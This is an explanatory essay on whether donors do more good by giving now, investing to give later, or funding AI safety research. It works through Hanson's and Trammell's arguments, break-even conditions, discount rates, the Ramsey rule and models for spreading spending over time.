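# Investing to give later, giving now, and funding AI safety research: which does more good in the long run?

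## What are the choices, and what does a comparison need?

Donors choose when to give as well as what to fund. They can give money today, or invest it for years or decades and then give a larger sum. Economists, philosophers and charity researchers have long disagreed about which does more good, in a debate usually called "giving now versus giving later". Some donors believe that research to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe is so valuable, and the time left to do it may be so short, that no investment return could make up for a delay.

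Suppose a donor has $10,000 and wants it to do as much good as possible. She could give aid now. William MacAskill's *When should an effective altruist donate?* (2019) cites an estimate of $3,500 per life saved for the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for insecticide-treated bednets, so her gift might save about three people. She could put the money in a fund that tracks the stock market for fifty years, then spend the proceeds on aid. She could fund AI safety research now, which mostly means paying for salaries and computing. Or she could invest the money and fund AI safety research later, with a bigger budget and a better idea of what the dangerous systems look like, provided the research can still make a difference by then.

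She can split the money between these options. She can also borrow to give more today, although Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, warns that this is risky. MacAskill says that most people think it odd to save for decades before giving, but fanatical to take out a loan to give sooner, and that few of them want Harvard to spend its endowment over the next few decades. These three reactions are hard to fit into one view about timing.

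### How the question arose

The choice between giving now and investing to give later became prominent in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. The best-known early discussion took place in April 2013 at the Berkeley Faculty Club, between the economist Robin Hanson and Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the most cost-effective charities. Scott Alexander's *Investment and Inefficient Charity* (2013) describes the event. Hanson told donors to invest their money and give it away just before they died, because investment returns had long exceeded economic growth. Hassenfeld replied that the best opportunities were running out. He said childhood vaccination had been the most cost-effective option in the 1960s, but vaccines now reached about 80% of children, and the rest were not going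 unvaccinated for lack of money.

Hanson (2013) conceded part of this in a follow-up post, *If More Now, Less Later*, accepting that a donor has good reason to give now if worthy recipients are becoming scarce or if the present is a time of unusual need or danger.

AI came into the argument through that second exception. Alexander expected a technological singularity, a point at which machine intelligence transforms the world, within about a century. He argued that influencing how it goes might be an extraordinarily good use of money that would no longer be available in fifty years. He added that the saver would never get to give if it went badly and killed everyone, and that nobody would need malaria nets if it went well.

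By July 2013 there were enough posts on the question for Julia Wise to summarize them in *Giving now vs. later* (2013). She listed two reasons to give now, which were the risk that donors become less altruistic with age and the incentive that gifts create for charities to prove that they work. The reasons she listed for waiting were better information and more money. The economist Philip Trammell said in a podcast interview, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), that most of this early writing dealt with global poverty and looked ahead about a decade. He wanted a formal model that could handle centuries.

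Large foundations face the same choice. MacAskill gives the example of Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which had potential assets of $11 billion and gave away a little over $200 million a year. It was trying to spend its capital quickly, but about 98% of it stayed invested each year.

### Four terms from the AI side

AI safety research is work to make advanced AI systems do what their makers intend and not cause catastrophe. Some researchers test systems for dangerous behaviour, some try to understand how they work internally, and others look for training methods that produce reliable goals.

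"Friendly AI" is an older term, common before about 2015, for very capable AI whose goals are good for humanity. In older writing about donations, "funding friendly AI" means roughly what "funding AI safety" means now.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can. Its arrival date matters a great deal to donors, because some research will be useful only if somebody finishes it before then. People disagree about when AGI will arrive and about what would count as AGI.

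An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify, but a war that killed a billion people would not if the survivors eventually rebuilt. Those who think AI could decide the long-run future usually have an existential catastrophe in mind. AGI might cause one or help prevent one, and either way it would affect everyone who could have lived afterwards.

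### Compounding, inflation and growth

Invested money compounds, which means that each year's return goes on to earn returns of its own. At 5%, $10,000 earns $500 in the first year and $525 in the second, because by then there is $10,500 at work. After *t* years at a yearly return *r*, the original sum has multiplied by (1 + *r*)^*t*. For the donor's $10,000 this gives, in round figures:

| Yearly return | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
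|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $12,200 | $26,900 | $72,400 |
| 5% | $16,300 | $114,700 | $1,315,000 |
| 7% | $19,700 | $294,600 | $8,677,000 |

Over ten years, money invested at 7% a year grows to about a fifth more than money invested at 5%. Over a hundred years it grows to more than six times as much, so any argument about investing for centuries depends heavily on a guess about the rate of return.

The comparison also needs a real rate of return, which is adjusted for inflation, rather than a nominal one. Alexander estimated that $10,000 at 7% would become about $300,000 in fifty years and added that his numbers were adjusted for inflation, "I think". If the 7% were nominal and prices rose by 3% a year, the real return would be about 3.9%, and the final sum would buy only what $67,000 buys today. MacAskill puts the real return on large American companies' shares over the past hundred years at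 about 7%, though he thinks investors should almost certainly expect less from now on.

Actual funds can do much worse than that. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Philadelphia and Boston to invest for two hundred years, and by 1990 the two funds held $2.3 million and $5 million. In *Parable of the Multiplier Hole*, Hanson found that, after inflation, they had grown 35-fold and 76-fold. Those are real returns of 1.8% and 2.2% a year, close to the lowest row of the table.

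The world economy compounds too. MacAskill puts its growth at about 2.25% a year, which would triple world output in fifty years. A fund earning a real 5% would grow more than elevenfold in that time, making it nearly four times as large relative to the world economy. A fund that only matched world growth would gain dollars without becoming a larger share of the economy. Growth figures can also include inflation by mistake. MacAskill writes that income per person rose by 4.3% a year over a recent 25-year period, but the World Bank series he cites is in current dollars, so part of that rise is inflation.

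### Expected value

The donor cannot know what any of her options will achieve, so these comparisons use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. MacAskill imagines someone who can either give $100,000 in instalments over a lifetime or save and give $110,000 at the end, with a 1% chance that some misfortune makes them keep the money instead. The second plan has an expected value of 99% of $110,000, or $108,900.

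Alexander made a rougher calculation for the possibility that the world ends, or outgrows charity, before the saver gives. He supposed that $10,000 given to Ethiopia would grow with its economy at 5% a year to about $115,000 after fifty years, and rounded this up to $150,000 because more than one generation would benefit. Investing would yield $300,000, so a saver who reached the end would be $150,000 ahead. A saver cut off before then would have forgone about $60,000 of benefit on average. Saving and giving now therefore come out equal when the chance of being cut off is a little over 70%. Alexander had expected the opposite result, and wrote that the analysis had more problems than he knew how to list. One of them is inflation. If investing yields $67,000 instead of $300,000, the saver comes out behind even if the world is certain to survive.

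Waiting can have a higher expected value than giving now, even when opportunities are getting worse. In another of MacAskill's examples, the best charity today does one unit of good per dollar. Each year there is a 10% chance that a new charity appears that does two. If none appears, the best available charity gets 20% worse. A donor who waits up to seven years has a 52% chance of finding the better charity, so waiting has an expected value of 1.04, compared with 1 for giving at once. MacAskill's figure assumes the donor does no good if the better charity never appears. If the donor instead gives to the best charity available after seven years, the expected value is about 1.14. MacAskill made up the probabilities to illustrate the reasoning, and if better charities appeared much less often, seven years would not be long enough.

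In that example, the fund stays the same size and only the good done by each dollar changes. MacAskill suspects that the good done per dollar matters more than the size of the fund. Investing a donation for thirty years at a real return of 7% multiplies it by about seven and a half. But the American government spends about $7 million to save one more life at home, two thousand times the $3,500 needed to save a life with bednets. A donor who learned of a gap like that while waiting would gain far more from the knowledge than from the interest. If she had already found the best option, she would learn nothing so valuable by waiting.

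Comparing aid with AI safety research is harder because the benefits come in different forms. Bednets save a fairly predictable number of people, while a research grant might slightly change the probability of an existential catastrophe. For illustration, if $10,000 lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a billion, it would save eight of the eight billion people alive today in expectation, before counting any future generations. If the true figure were one in ten billion, it would save less than one life in expectation, and bednets would save more, still leaving out future generations. Nobody can measure probabilities this small, so estimates rest on argument and judgement.

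### Discounting money and discounting wellbeing

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which someone reduces the weight of a future benefit when comparing it with a present one. Discounting is the reverse of compounding, so the present value of a future amount is that amount divided by (1 + *d*)^*t*, where *d* is the discount rate and *t* is the number of years. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, calculated the present value of $1 million due in a hundred years. It is about $370,000 at 1%, about $52,000 at 3%, and $1,152 at 7%.

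Governments routinely discount future benefits. The British Treasury, for example, treats £100 today as worth more than a promise of £100 later (Parashuraman 2026, for Reuters). Officials adjust for inflation separately, before they discount. There are different reasons for discounting, and they do not all apply to the same things. Christian Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, distinguishes pure time preference, which is valuing a benefit less only because it comes later, from the economic argument that people in the future will be richer and so will get less out of each extra pound.

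The second reason holds for money but not obviously for wellbeing. HM Treasury's guidance *Discounting* (February 2026) used a standard rate of 3.5%, made up of 0.5 percentage points for pure time preference, 1 point for the risk of catastrophe, and 2 points because people would be richer. For health, the Treasury dropped the last part and used 1.5%, since an extra year of life is no less welcome to someone with a higher income. At those rates, £100 of ordinary benefit thirty years away counted as about £36 today, and £100 of health benefit as about £64.

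Economists still disagree about how to discount health. In *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a November 2026 discussion from York Health Economics Consortium, Hayden Holmes points out that people cannot save, trade or bank health as they can money. Mark Freeman and Ben Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, preferred to convert each year's health effects into money and discount them like everything else. They noted that the answer hardly changes if the money value of health rises by about 2% a year. They also recommended a standard rate of 3%, which the government has since adopted (University of York, 2026).

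A donor who values a life in 2076 as much as a life today can still discount future money, because a dollar will probably buy less wellbeing by then.

### The four rates

Most of what follows turns on four yearly rates.

- *r*, the real rate of return, is the yearly growth of invested money after inflation.
- *h*, the yearly risk of loss, is the chance each year that the fund is lost to its purpose, because somebody seizes, wastes or diverts it, or because a disaster destroys it. A donor-advised fund, an account that can pay out only to charities, stops the donor from keeping the money for herself but leaves other risks in place.
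- *c*, the rising cost of doing good, is the yearly rate at which the price of achieving a given amount of good goes up. Hassenfeld's point about vaccines was a claim that *c* is high. It is negative if new knowledge or technology makes good works cheaper.
- *f*, follow-on growth, is the yearly rate at which the benefits of a gift made today themselves grow. A child who escapes malaria may learn more at school, earn more as an adult, and spend some of it on the next generation.

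A higher *r* favours waiting, while a higher *h*, *c* or *f* favours giving now. Waiting is better when the return minus the risk of loss is greater than the sum of the other two rates. The rates can differ between aid and AI safety research, and they can change over time. The cost of useful safety work might fall for years as researchers learn what to do, then become infinite if an AGI that nobody can correct arrives.

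Most parts of the Treasury's old discount rate reappear in this list. Growing wealth, which makes each pound matter less, belongs in *c*, and the risk of catastrophe belongs in *h*. A donor who has counted them there should not discount for them again. Pure time preference is not one of the four rates, and a donor who gives equal weight to people whenever they live would set it at zero.

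## How does the argument for investing first work?

The idea of investing first predates the 2013 debate at Berkeley, and Hanson was sceptical of it at first. In 2003 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed "charitable procrastination" on an internet mailing list. Dai argued that poor people cannot buy cheap American index funds, so a donor who invests the money and leaves it to charity in a will earns them a return they could not get themselves. Hanson (2003) replied that poor people cannot borrow cheaply either, so some of them would gain more from having the money early, and the donor cannot tell which ones.

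Hanson later changed his mind and became the best-known advocate of waiting. The case he put to donors in 2013 has four premises:

- Investments have long earned more than economies have grown.
- The benefits of a gift made today grow at about the rate of the economy, while invested money grows at the rate of return.
- People in the future will need help about as much as people do now, and helping them matters as much.
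- A living donor can look after the money and will hand it over at the end.

If all four are true, a donor does the most good by investing throughout her life and giving everything away shortly before she dies.

### The premises

According to *Investment and Inefficient Charity*, Hanson said that returns had beaten growth for 3,000 years. Growth was slow for most of that time. The estimates in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) start at 0.13% a year around the year 920 and reach only 0.5% by 1750, so any lender who usually got his money back would have done better than the economy. The economist Tyler Cowen argued that returns may fall below growth unless catastrophic risks are large. Hanson answered in *Let Us Give To Future*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that returns had historically "consistently exceeded growth rates".

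He said in an interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Why we have to lie to ourselves about why we do what we do*) that shares and property in the major developed countries had each returned about 5% a year over the past century, and that this doubles money about every 13 years and multiplies it a thousandfold in 130. At exactly 5%, money takes a little over 14 years to double and grows about 570-fold in 130 years.

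Good aid can pay off much faster than an economy grows, but this is less of a problem for the premise about gifts than it seems. Paul Christiano, who had organised the Berkeley event, explained why in a 2013 post also called *Giving now vs. later*. The fast early gains come whenever the donor gives, and after that the benefits spread out and grow with the rest of the economy. Suppose a gift earns a poor family 20% in its first year and 3% a year from then on, while a fund earns 5%. A donor who waits one year gains a year at 5% and loses a year at 3%, because the family still gets its 20% a year later. After fifty years, the delayed gift is worth about 2% more. Christiano concluded that a donor should hurry only if the early gains available from aid are shrinking faster than the gap between market returns and growth.

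Several readers of Alexander's post rejected the premise that future needs count as much as present ones. One asked what flood victims were supposed to eat while the donor's money compounded. Alexander replied with a case in which $10 could save one flood victim today or, if invested for fifty years, ten victims then, and said he saw no reason to favour the one. Some readers replied more convincingly that the person saved today will work, raise children and perhaps help others, so the early gift has fifty years of further effects to weigh against the other nine lives.

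Hanson limits his argument to investing during the donor's lifetime because after her death she has to rely on others to understand and carry out her wishes, which economists call an agency cost. He told Wiblin and Harris that a thousandfold gain could outweigh much of this inefficiency, but he thinks waiting until old age is easier to defend. Besides earning interest, waiting gives donors time to gain experience and contacts. Hanson expects these to make them better at giving, just as people who start businesses do best at around 40 or 50.

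### Why donors' motives do not settle it

Hanson thinks hardly anyone follows this advice because people give largely to show others that they feel empathy and would make good friends and allies. They form most of their relationships when young, so they want to look generous then, even though they have little money and little idea how to use it, and a promise to help strangers in fifty years wouldn't impress anyone. Alexander was uncomfortable at how accurately this described him. When he imagined giving one lump sum just before death, he protested that he needed to be a good person before then.

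None of this is evidence that waiting does more good, because someone who gives early to win admiration can still have picked the best time. People can also agree with Hanson for bad reasons, such as miserliness. One of Alexander's readers argued that an argument that excuses people from doing anything also deserves suspicion.

Motives do matter to the premise that the donor will eventually give the money away. If she gives mainly for the credit, she may keep the money when she is old because giving it would then earn her less credit. Hanson accepted in the interview that people have reason to doubt a promise to give later, and suggested an institution that would hold the donor to that promise.

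### The break-even condition

The four rates defined earlier turn the argument into a test. Suppose a donor has *D* dollars, and one unit of good, such as a life saved, costs *p* dollars today. If she gives now, she buys *D*/*p* units, and their benefits grow at the follow-on rate *f*. After *T* years the gift is worth

(*D*/*p*) × (1 + *f*)^*T*

If she invests, the money grows at *r*. Each year it has a chance *h* of being lost to its purpose, so its expected size is *D* × (1 + *r*)^*T* × (1 − *h*)^*T*. Meanwhile the price of a unit of good has risen to *p* × (1 + *c*)^*T*. A gift in year *T* is therefore worth

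(*D*/*p*) × [(1 + *r*)(1 − *h*) / (1 + *c*)]^*T*

Waiting is better when the second expression is larger. The size of the gift, today's price and the number of years all cancel, leaving

(1 + *r*)(1 − *h*) > (1 + *c*)(1 + *f*)

Multiplying small rates together gives very small numbers. Leaving those out gives the break-even condition:

*r* − *h* > *c* + *f*

Each of Hanson's premises supplies one term:

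- The history of investment returns supplies *r*.
- The claim that gifts grow with the economy sets *f* equal to economic growth.
- The claim that future people will need help just as much sets *c* at zero.
- The claim that a living donor can look after her own money sets *h* near zero.

What remains is his original rule, that waiting wins if returns exceed growth.

Small changes in these rates can change which option does more good. With a return of 5%, a 1% risk of loss, costs rising at 1% and follow-on growth of 2%, the left side is 4% and the right side is 3%. After fifty years, the investor does about 57% more good in expectation. If the risk of loss is 2.5% instead, she does about 27% less good.

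Because the number of years cancels, the condition gives the same result every year for as long as the rates stay the same. A donor who should wait this year should then wait next year too, and so never gives. *The philanthropist's paradox*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that she may end up committed to holding the money until the end of time, when it can do no good. In Hanson's version, her death ends the waiting, because *h* rises sharply once she can no longer supervise the fund. She can also check the condition each year and give when the result changes.

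### Hanson's revised version

Soon after the Berkeley talk, Hanson decided that his requirement had been too strict. In *If More Now, Less Later* he argued that returns need only be positive, whether or not they exceed growth. He reasoned that someone who saves a dollar gives up whatever else it would have done, including useful side effects later, such as better health or a new skill. She would save it only if she expected the dollar plus interest to help her future self more than those side effects would. So for anyone who saves, *r* must be higher than *f*. If *c* and *h* are zero, this is all the condition requires.

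This does not work for people who save nothing and have already borrowed all they can. A gift may let them repay a moneylender or buy medicine they badly need, so *f* can be far above *r*. Hanson grants that if a recipient borrows at a higher rate than the donor can earn, a donor who wants to help that person might do better to give now. He adds that if others will be in the same position later, the donor can do more good by waiting and helping them. But he had noted in a reply to Wei Dai that people who receive charity usually cannot borrow cheaply. The exception may therefore cover many of the people donors most want to help, and for them the argument still depends on the premise about growth.

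Recipients could also invest the money themselves. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* uses the example of a donor who gives $10 billion to poor people through GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash. If the recipients put it all into a global share fund earning 7% a year, they and their heirs would have $8.68 trillion by 2126. A donor who invested it for them at the same return would end up with no more. Most recipients would surely spend much of the money sooner, so a donor who invests instead of giving now has to believe either that the recipients would be wrong to do so or that people born later have a claim to the money that the recipients would ignore.

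### Alexander's fifty-year calculation

Alexander estimated in 2013 that giving $10,000 to Ethiopia immediately would produce $150,000 of benefit, while investing it for fifty years would produce $300,000.

To find what the saver would lose if the world ended or outgrew charity first, he asked how much a gift would have been worth by the time the end came. His figures were $15,000 after ten years, $25,000 after twenty, $45,000 after thirty, $70,000 after forty, and $150,000 just before the fiftieth year. Treating those dates as equally likely gives an average of $61,000, which he rounded to $60,000. If *p* is the chance of an early end, the two plans come out equal when

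60,000 × *p* = 150,000 × (1 − *p*)

so *p* is 150/210, or about 71%.

Some of his simplifications make waiting look worse than it is. He checked only five dates, and the last is worth far more than the rest. The loss averages about $43,000 over the whole fifty years at 5% growth. He also rounded the gift's final value up from $115,000 to $150,000 without doing the same for the invested money. Correcting both raises the threshold from 71% to 81%. The threshold should perhaps be even higher, because a gift grows at 5% only if the recipients reinvest what it earns, and wealth still tied up in farms and shops when the world ends will not have helped anyone.

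The assumed return matters much more than any of this. The following table uses the corrected figures and changes only the return:

| Real return on the investment | Value after 50 years | Waiting wins unless the chance of an early end exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $295,000 | 81% |
| 6% | $184,000 | 62% |
| 5.5% | $145,000 | 42% |
| 5% | $115,000 | 0% (the plans tie if there is no risk) |
| 3.5% | $56,000 | Giving now wins at any level of risk |

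Alexander took his 7% from "a couple of investment sites", which seem to have been a poor source. In London Business School's *Investors are in denial*, Paul Marsh, a finance professor at the school, warned that asset managers and sellers of savings products often projected returns that were too high. Jeff Kaufman, who had questioned the figure under Alexander's post, found in *What Rate of Return Should You Expect?* (2013) that Marsh and two colleagues expected investors around the world to earn no more than 3.5% a year after inflation on shares over the next twenty to thirty years. Kaufman calculated that this lower rate would reduce the gain over sixty years from sixtyfold to eightfold. In Alexander's comparison, that reduction makes giving now the better choice even if the world is certain to survive.

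Alexander also underrated the effect of rising costs. He noted that waiting would lose its advantage if charity became half as effective over the fifty years, which he called "a pretty high bar". But the cost of doing good would only have to rise 1.4% a year for that to happen. Hassenfeld's history of vaccination suggests that costs can rise at least that fast once donors have paid for the easiest work.

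Carl Shulman, a researcher, raised a related problem in a comment on the post: Alexander had valued the gift as if it were cash spread across the whole Ethiopian economy. A good programme might create $10 of local benefit per dollar before its returns settled down to the growth rate. If equally good programmes still exist in 2063, this multiplies both sides by ten and the threshold doesn't change. If the best programme by then creates only $5 per dollar, Alexander's figures give $1.5 million either way, and any risk makes giving now the better choice.

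The comparison also depends on how the fund is lost. If the world ends, the saver loses her fund, but the early gift also stops growing. If a swindler takes the fund, Ethiopia carries on as before, and the saver has given up the full $115,000 from giving early. In that case, at a return of 7%, waiting does more good only if the chance of losing the fund is below 61%. The break-even condition treats every loss as fraud, so it somewhat understates the case for waiting when the danger is the end of the world.

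### A googol dollars for the far future

Hanson had already taken compounding much further in *For Discount Rates* (2008), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had argued against discounting the future. Hanson imagined a billionaire who builds an asteroid deflection system that protects every place on Earth equally. Rich, crowded cities offer to pay for more protection, and poor, empty regions ask for less protection and a share of the savings. The billionaire agrees to make the protection unequal because everybody gains. Hanson argued that the same reasoning applies across time, so if people in some future century would rather have money than protection against a disaster, the way to help them is to invest for them.

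He then gave an extreme case in which money grows at 2% a year for 12,000 years, multiplying by about 10^103. Even if there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the recipients exist and get the money, the expected gain is still about 10^100. He asked anyone not eager to make this investment, "how can you claim to care the tiniest bit about them?" He concluded that almost nobody cares about the far future, because people who did would have saved so much that returns would have fallen. He suspected that those who support policies for the sake of distant generations want to control the future more than to enrich it.

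That conclusion depends on people knowing about the offer and believing it. A reader of *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* (2013) complained that Hanson assumes everyone has already heard an argument that is largely his own, then works out what is wrong with them for not acting on it. Hearing the argument did affect the post's writer, who had trouble imagining what could outweigh a factor of a googol and promised to set aside money for people 12,000 years from now unless somebody produced a good objection. Several readers replied that the money would face some risk of loss every year, and that a single 1 in 1,000 chance was far too small an allowance for this. Hanson's own post gives another innocent reason why people don't act on the argument, which is that the law makes such long-term saving very difficult.

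The return itself is also impossible to believe. Hanson (2009) made this point about economic growth, arguing in *Limits to growth* that current rates cannot last another ten thousand years. By his calculation, which the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes, an economy that doubles every fifteen years would grow by a factor of 10^200 in that time. Our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support 10^140 people at today's standard of living. Slower growth only postpones the problem. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, calculated in *This Can't Go On* that after 8,200 years of 2% growth, the world would need several economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy.

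Hanson's fund runs into the same limit. World output today is roughly $100 trillion a year. One dollar invested at 2% would grow to that amount in about 1,600 years. After 12,000 years, it would be worth about 10^19 times today's world output for each atom in the galaxy.

*This can go on pt 2* defends the possibility of very high long-run growth by arguing that human intuitions about such enormous values are unreliable. Value can grow without a proportional increase in matter, so counting atoms does not strictly prove that growth must stop. But the same series of posts proposes a future in which growth slows but remains significant for thousands of years, and a fund that needs 2% every year for 12,000 years could not rely on slowing growth.

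A large fund would reach an economic limit much earlier. If $10,000 earned 5% a year while the world economy grew at 2.25%, it would equal a year's world output in about 870 years. Hanson accepts that a fund could not outgrow the economy forever. In *Stubborn Attachments*, his review of Cowen's 2018 book of the same name, he wrote that organisations which kept reinvesting would eventually own most of the world's assets and drive returns down. He would welcome that, since low returns make investors care more about the distant future. Christiano also expects returns and growth to meet, but only in the very long run. Once they meet, *r* no longer exceeds *f*, so the case for waiting no longer holds.

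Hanson's challenge to people who say they care about the future doesn't depend on the googol. In *Parable of the Multiplier Hole*, he imagined a hole in space that turns every coin thrown into it into a million coins for strangers on the other side, and asked how small the multiple would have to be before people stopped throwing. At 2% a year, a fund needs about 700 years to grow a millionfold. That is well within the limit set by the number of atoms, but about three and a half times as long as Franklin's two funds lasted.

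## Why would a patient giver gain from other people's impatience?

Hanson based his claim that returns exceed growth mainly on history. Trammell (2018), in *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later*, offered a reason to expect waiting to remain worthwhile. RPTP stands for "rate of pure time preference". Most people care less about their wellbeing next year than about their wellbeing now, and less about their descendants than about themselves, so they invest only if the return makes up for this. A donor who cares equally about people whenever they live earns the same return but doesn't need to be compensated for impatience.

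### The Ramsey rule

The argument uses a formula named after the economist Frank Ramsey, who published it in 1928:

*r* = ρ + η*g*

- ρ (rho) is investors' rate of pure time preference.
- *g* is the yearly growth of their consumption, meaning what they spend on themselves.
- η (eta) is the curvature, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

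Someone who invests a dollar for a year instead of spending it gets 1 + *r* dollars. Each of those does her less good than a dollar would today, by a factor of (1 + *g*)^η, because she will be richer. She also discounts the result, dividing it by 1 + ρ, because she has to wait for it. She saves more if investing still looks better than spending, and less if it looks worse. When everybody has adjusted, 1 + *r* equals (1 + ρ)(1 + *g*)^η, which for small rates is the Ramsey rule.

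If consumption grows at 2% and η is 2, the second term is 4%. Adding 2% for impatience gives a return of 6%, and adding 3% gives 7%. The Treasury's old discount rate had the same structure, with an extra percentage point for the risk of catastrophe.

Suppose a donor can give $100 today or $106 next year. Each dollar will do about 4% less good next year, so the later gift does about 1.9% more good. The recipient would be indifferent between the two gifts because she discounts next year's wellbeing by 2%, but the donor doesn't discount it and so counts the 1.9% as a gain. If the rates stay the same, a gift delayed by 50 years does 2.6 times as much good as giving today, and one delayed by 100 years does 6.7 times as much.

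This simplifies the break-even condition. If the recipients consume the gift, it has no follow-on growth, so *f* is zero. The cost of doing good rises at η*g*, so *r* minus *c* is just ρ. Waiting therefore wins when

ρ > *h*

Hanson's argument required returns to exceed growth, but Trammell's only requires other people's annual rate of impatience to exceed the fund's annual risk of being lost. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that his argument would work even if growth stopped, as long as impatience continued.

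Some of *h* may cancel out as well. If everyone knows there is a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that kills everybody, investors will want an annual return about one percentage point higher. The patient donor is then compensated for that risk too. She isn't compensated for risks that only her own fund faces, such as dishonest trustees, or for catastrophes that investors don't foresee.

Trammell's favourite illustration is land. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% of the price of owning the land outright, so someone who buys land and leases it out for a century has effectively paid 10% of the price for everything after that. If rents grow steadily, these prices imply that the return on land exceeds the growth of rents by about 2.3% a year. Impatience accounts for all of that gap if η is 1, but for only 0.3 percentage points of it if η is 2 and growth is 2%.

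### Giving to the rich of the 24th century

Trammell also considered a deliberately unfavourable case for waiting, in which global poverty disappears and a fund can eventually give only to people who are already rich. He compared giving to the world's poorest people today with giving to ordinary investors in rich countries after 279 years. At 2% growth, those investors would be about 250 times richer than investors are now, but at a 4.4% return, the fund would have grown about 165,000-fold. He calculated that that growth would be just enough for the later gift to do more good.

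The case of giving the money to rich investors, which nobody proposes doing, is meant to set a limit on how fast the cost of doing good can rise. Aid to poor people may become more expensive very quickly for a few decades, but the cheapest way of helping anyone can never cost more than giving money to investors. In the long run, then, costs cannot rise faster than η*g*, while the fund grows at η*g* plus ρ.

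The 279 years depend heavily on the curvature. To see how much, suppose that an investor in a rich country today consumes fifty times as much as one of the world's poorest people, and keep Trammell's rates of return and growth:

| Curvature (η) | Years until the gift to investors does more good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 168 |
| 1.2 | 243 |
| 1.59 | 537 |
| 2 | 2,265 |

GiveWell sometimes uses the value of 1.59, according to a more recent post, *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*. Investors can look up past returns and growth, but they have to judge η themselves. The higher they set η, the less of the return they attribute to impatience. With returns of 4.4% and growth of 2%, impatience is 2.4% if η is 1 and 0.4% if η is 2.

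The same thing happens with real data on poor people. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* uses a return of 5.2% on global shares over 125 years, and finds that income at the world's 10th percentile grew by 2.62% a year over 35 years. With η at 1, waiting 50 years makes a cash gift do about 3.5 times as much good. With η at 1.59, it does only 1.6 times as much, and a 1% yearly risk of loss removes that gain.

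Trammell acknowledged that his case assumes utilitarianism, the view that the best action produces the most total wellbeing. It fails if badly off people have a stronger claim to help, or if money stops improving people's lives at some level of wealth. He answered the second problem by saying that nobody knows what money will buy in 300 years, and that a small chance of it buying something wonderful could account for most of the expected value. That is possible, but the case then depends on goods that nobody can describe yet.

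### Why not wait forever?

In his 2018 post, Trammell answered the paradox of the donor who never gives by pointing out that the chance to profit from other people's impatience must eventually end. This could happen because a government is about to seize the money, the world is running out of good investments, or the world is about to end. If the end of the world were the only possible cause, the best plan would be to keep investing and give everything away on the final day.

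A donor who cares only about people alive when she makes her decision has a worse problem. In 2017 she might plan to invest for fifty years and then help the people from 2017 who are still alive. But by 2067 she also cares about a new generation, so she decides to wait until 2117 for the same reason. If she keeps doing this, the money will help nobody who was alive in 2017. She could foresee this and legally bind herself to give in 2067, but in 2067 she would wish she were free to wait.

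A more practical solution for a donor with a large fund is to spread her spending over time. The first million dollars spent on a problem in a given year usually achieves more than the hundredth million, but the break-even condition treats every dollar as doing the same amount of good, however many she spends at once. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) therefore modelled how she should spread her spending when the return, the cost of the good and the discount rate can all change from year to year.

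When the rates are constant and she is the only funder, the solution is simple. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives the formula and credits it to Ramsey and Trammell. For a donor without pure time preference, the share of the fund to spend each year is

(*r*η − *r* + *h*) / η

Here η measures how quickly the donor's own spending runs into diminishing returns. If η is 1, the rate of return doesn't affect how much she should spend, because a higher return would give her more money later but each later dollar would do proportionately less good. She should spend a fraction *h* of her fund each year, so a donor with a 1% yearly risk of loss spends 1% and invests the rest.

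The following table shows what this means for a fund of $100 million earning 5%, provided the fund survives:

| Yearly risk of loss | Curvature | Share spent | Spending in the first year | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1% | $1.0 million | $7.4 million | $54.6 million |
| 1% | 2 | 3% | $3.0 million | $8.2 million | $22.2 million |
| 5% | 1 | 5% | $5.0 million | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |

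The donor in the first row spends less than the one in the last row for about 40 years, and more after that. Neither waits forever. The paradox returns only if diminishing returns are weak. With a 5% return and a 1% risk of loss, the formula gives a negative share whenever η is below 0.8, so postponing is always better than spending and there is no best plan.

### Sharing a cause with impatient funders

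Most causes have several funders. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models funders who all contribute to the same public good, which benefits everyone who cares about it, whoever pays. Each funder decides how to spread a fixed budget over time. They all care about total spending on the good, but some discount the future more than others. In the simplest versions of the model, the impatient funders do all the early spending and the patient ones spend nothing until later.

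One reason is that impatient funders are already spending more than patient ones would like. The other is that impatient funders can free-ride on a patient funder's gifts. Suppose a patient funder gives a research institute $1 million this year. An impatient funder of the same institute can then give $1 million less this year and spread that money over the years in which it already planned to give. The institute ends up with the same budget as if the patient funder had given the $1 million to the impatient one.

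Suppose two funders have $100 million each and a curvature of 1. Both face a 1% yearly risk of a catastrophe that would make all their money useless, and the impatient one also has a pure time preference of 2% a year. On its own, the impatient funder would spend 3% of its fund a year, starting at $3 million. The patient funder would like the two funds together to spend 1% a year, starting at $2 million. The impatient funder's spending already exceeds that, so the patient funder waits to give.

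If the impatient funder stuck to its original schedule, the patient one would start spending after 23 years. But the impatient funder knows that more money is coming. It starts at $4 million a year instead and runs out after 46 years, when the patient funder takes over. If both commit to their schedules at the start, the year of the handover, *T*, comes from

e^(0.03*T*) = 1 + (0.03 × impatient budget) / (0.01 × patient budget)

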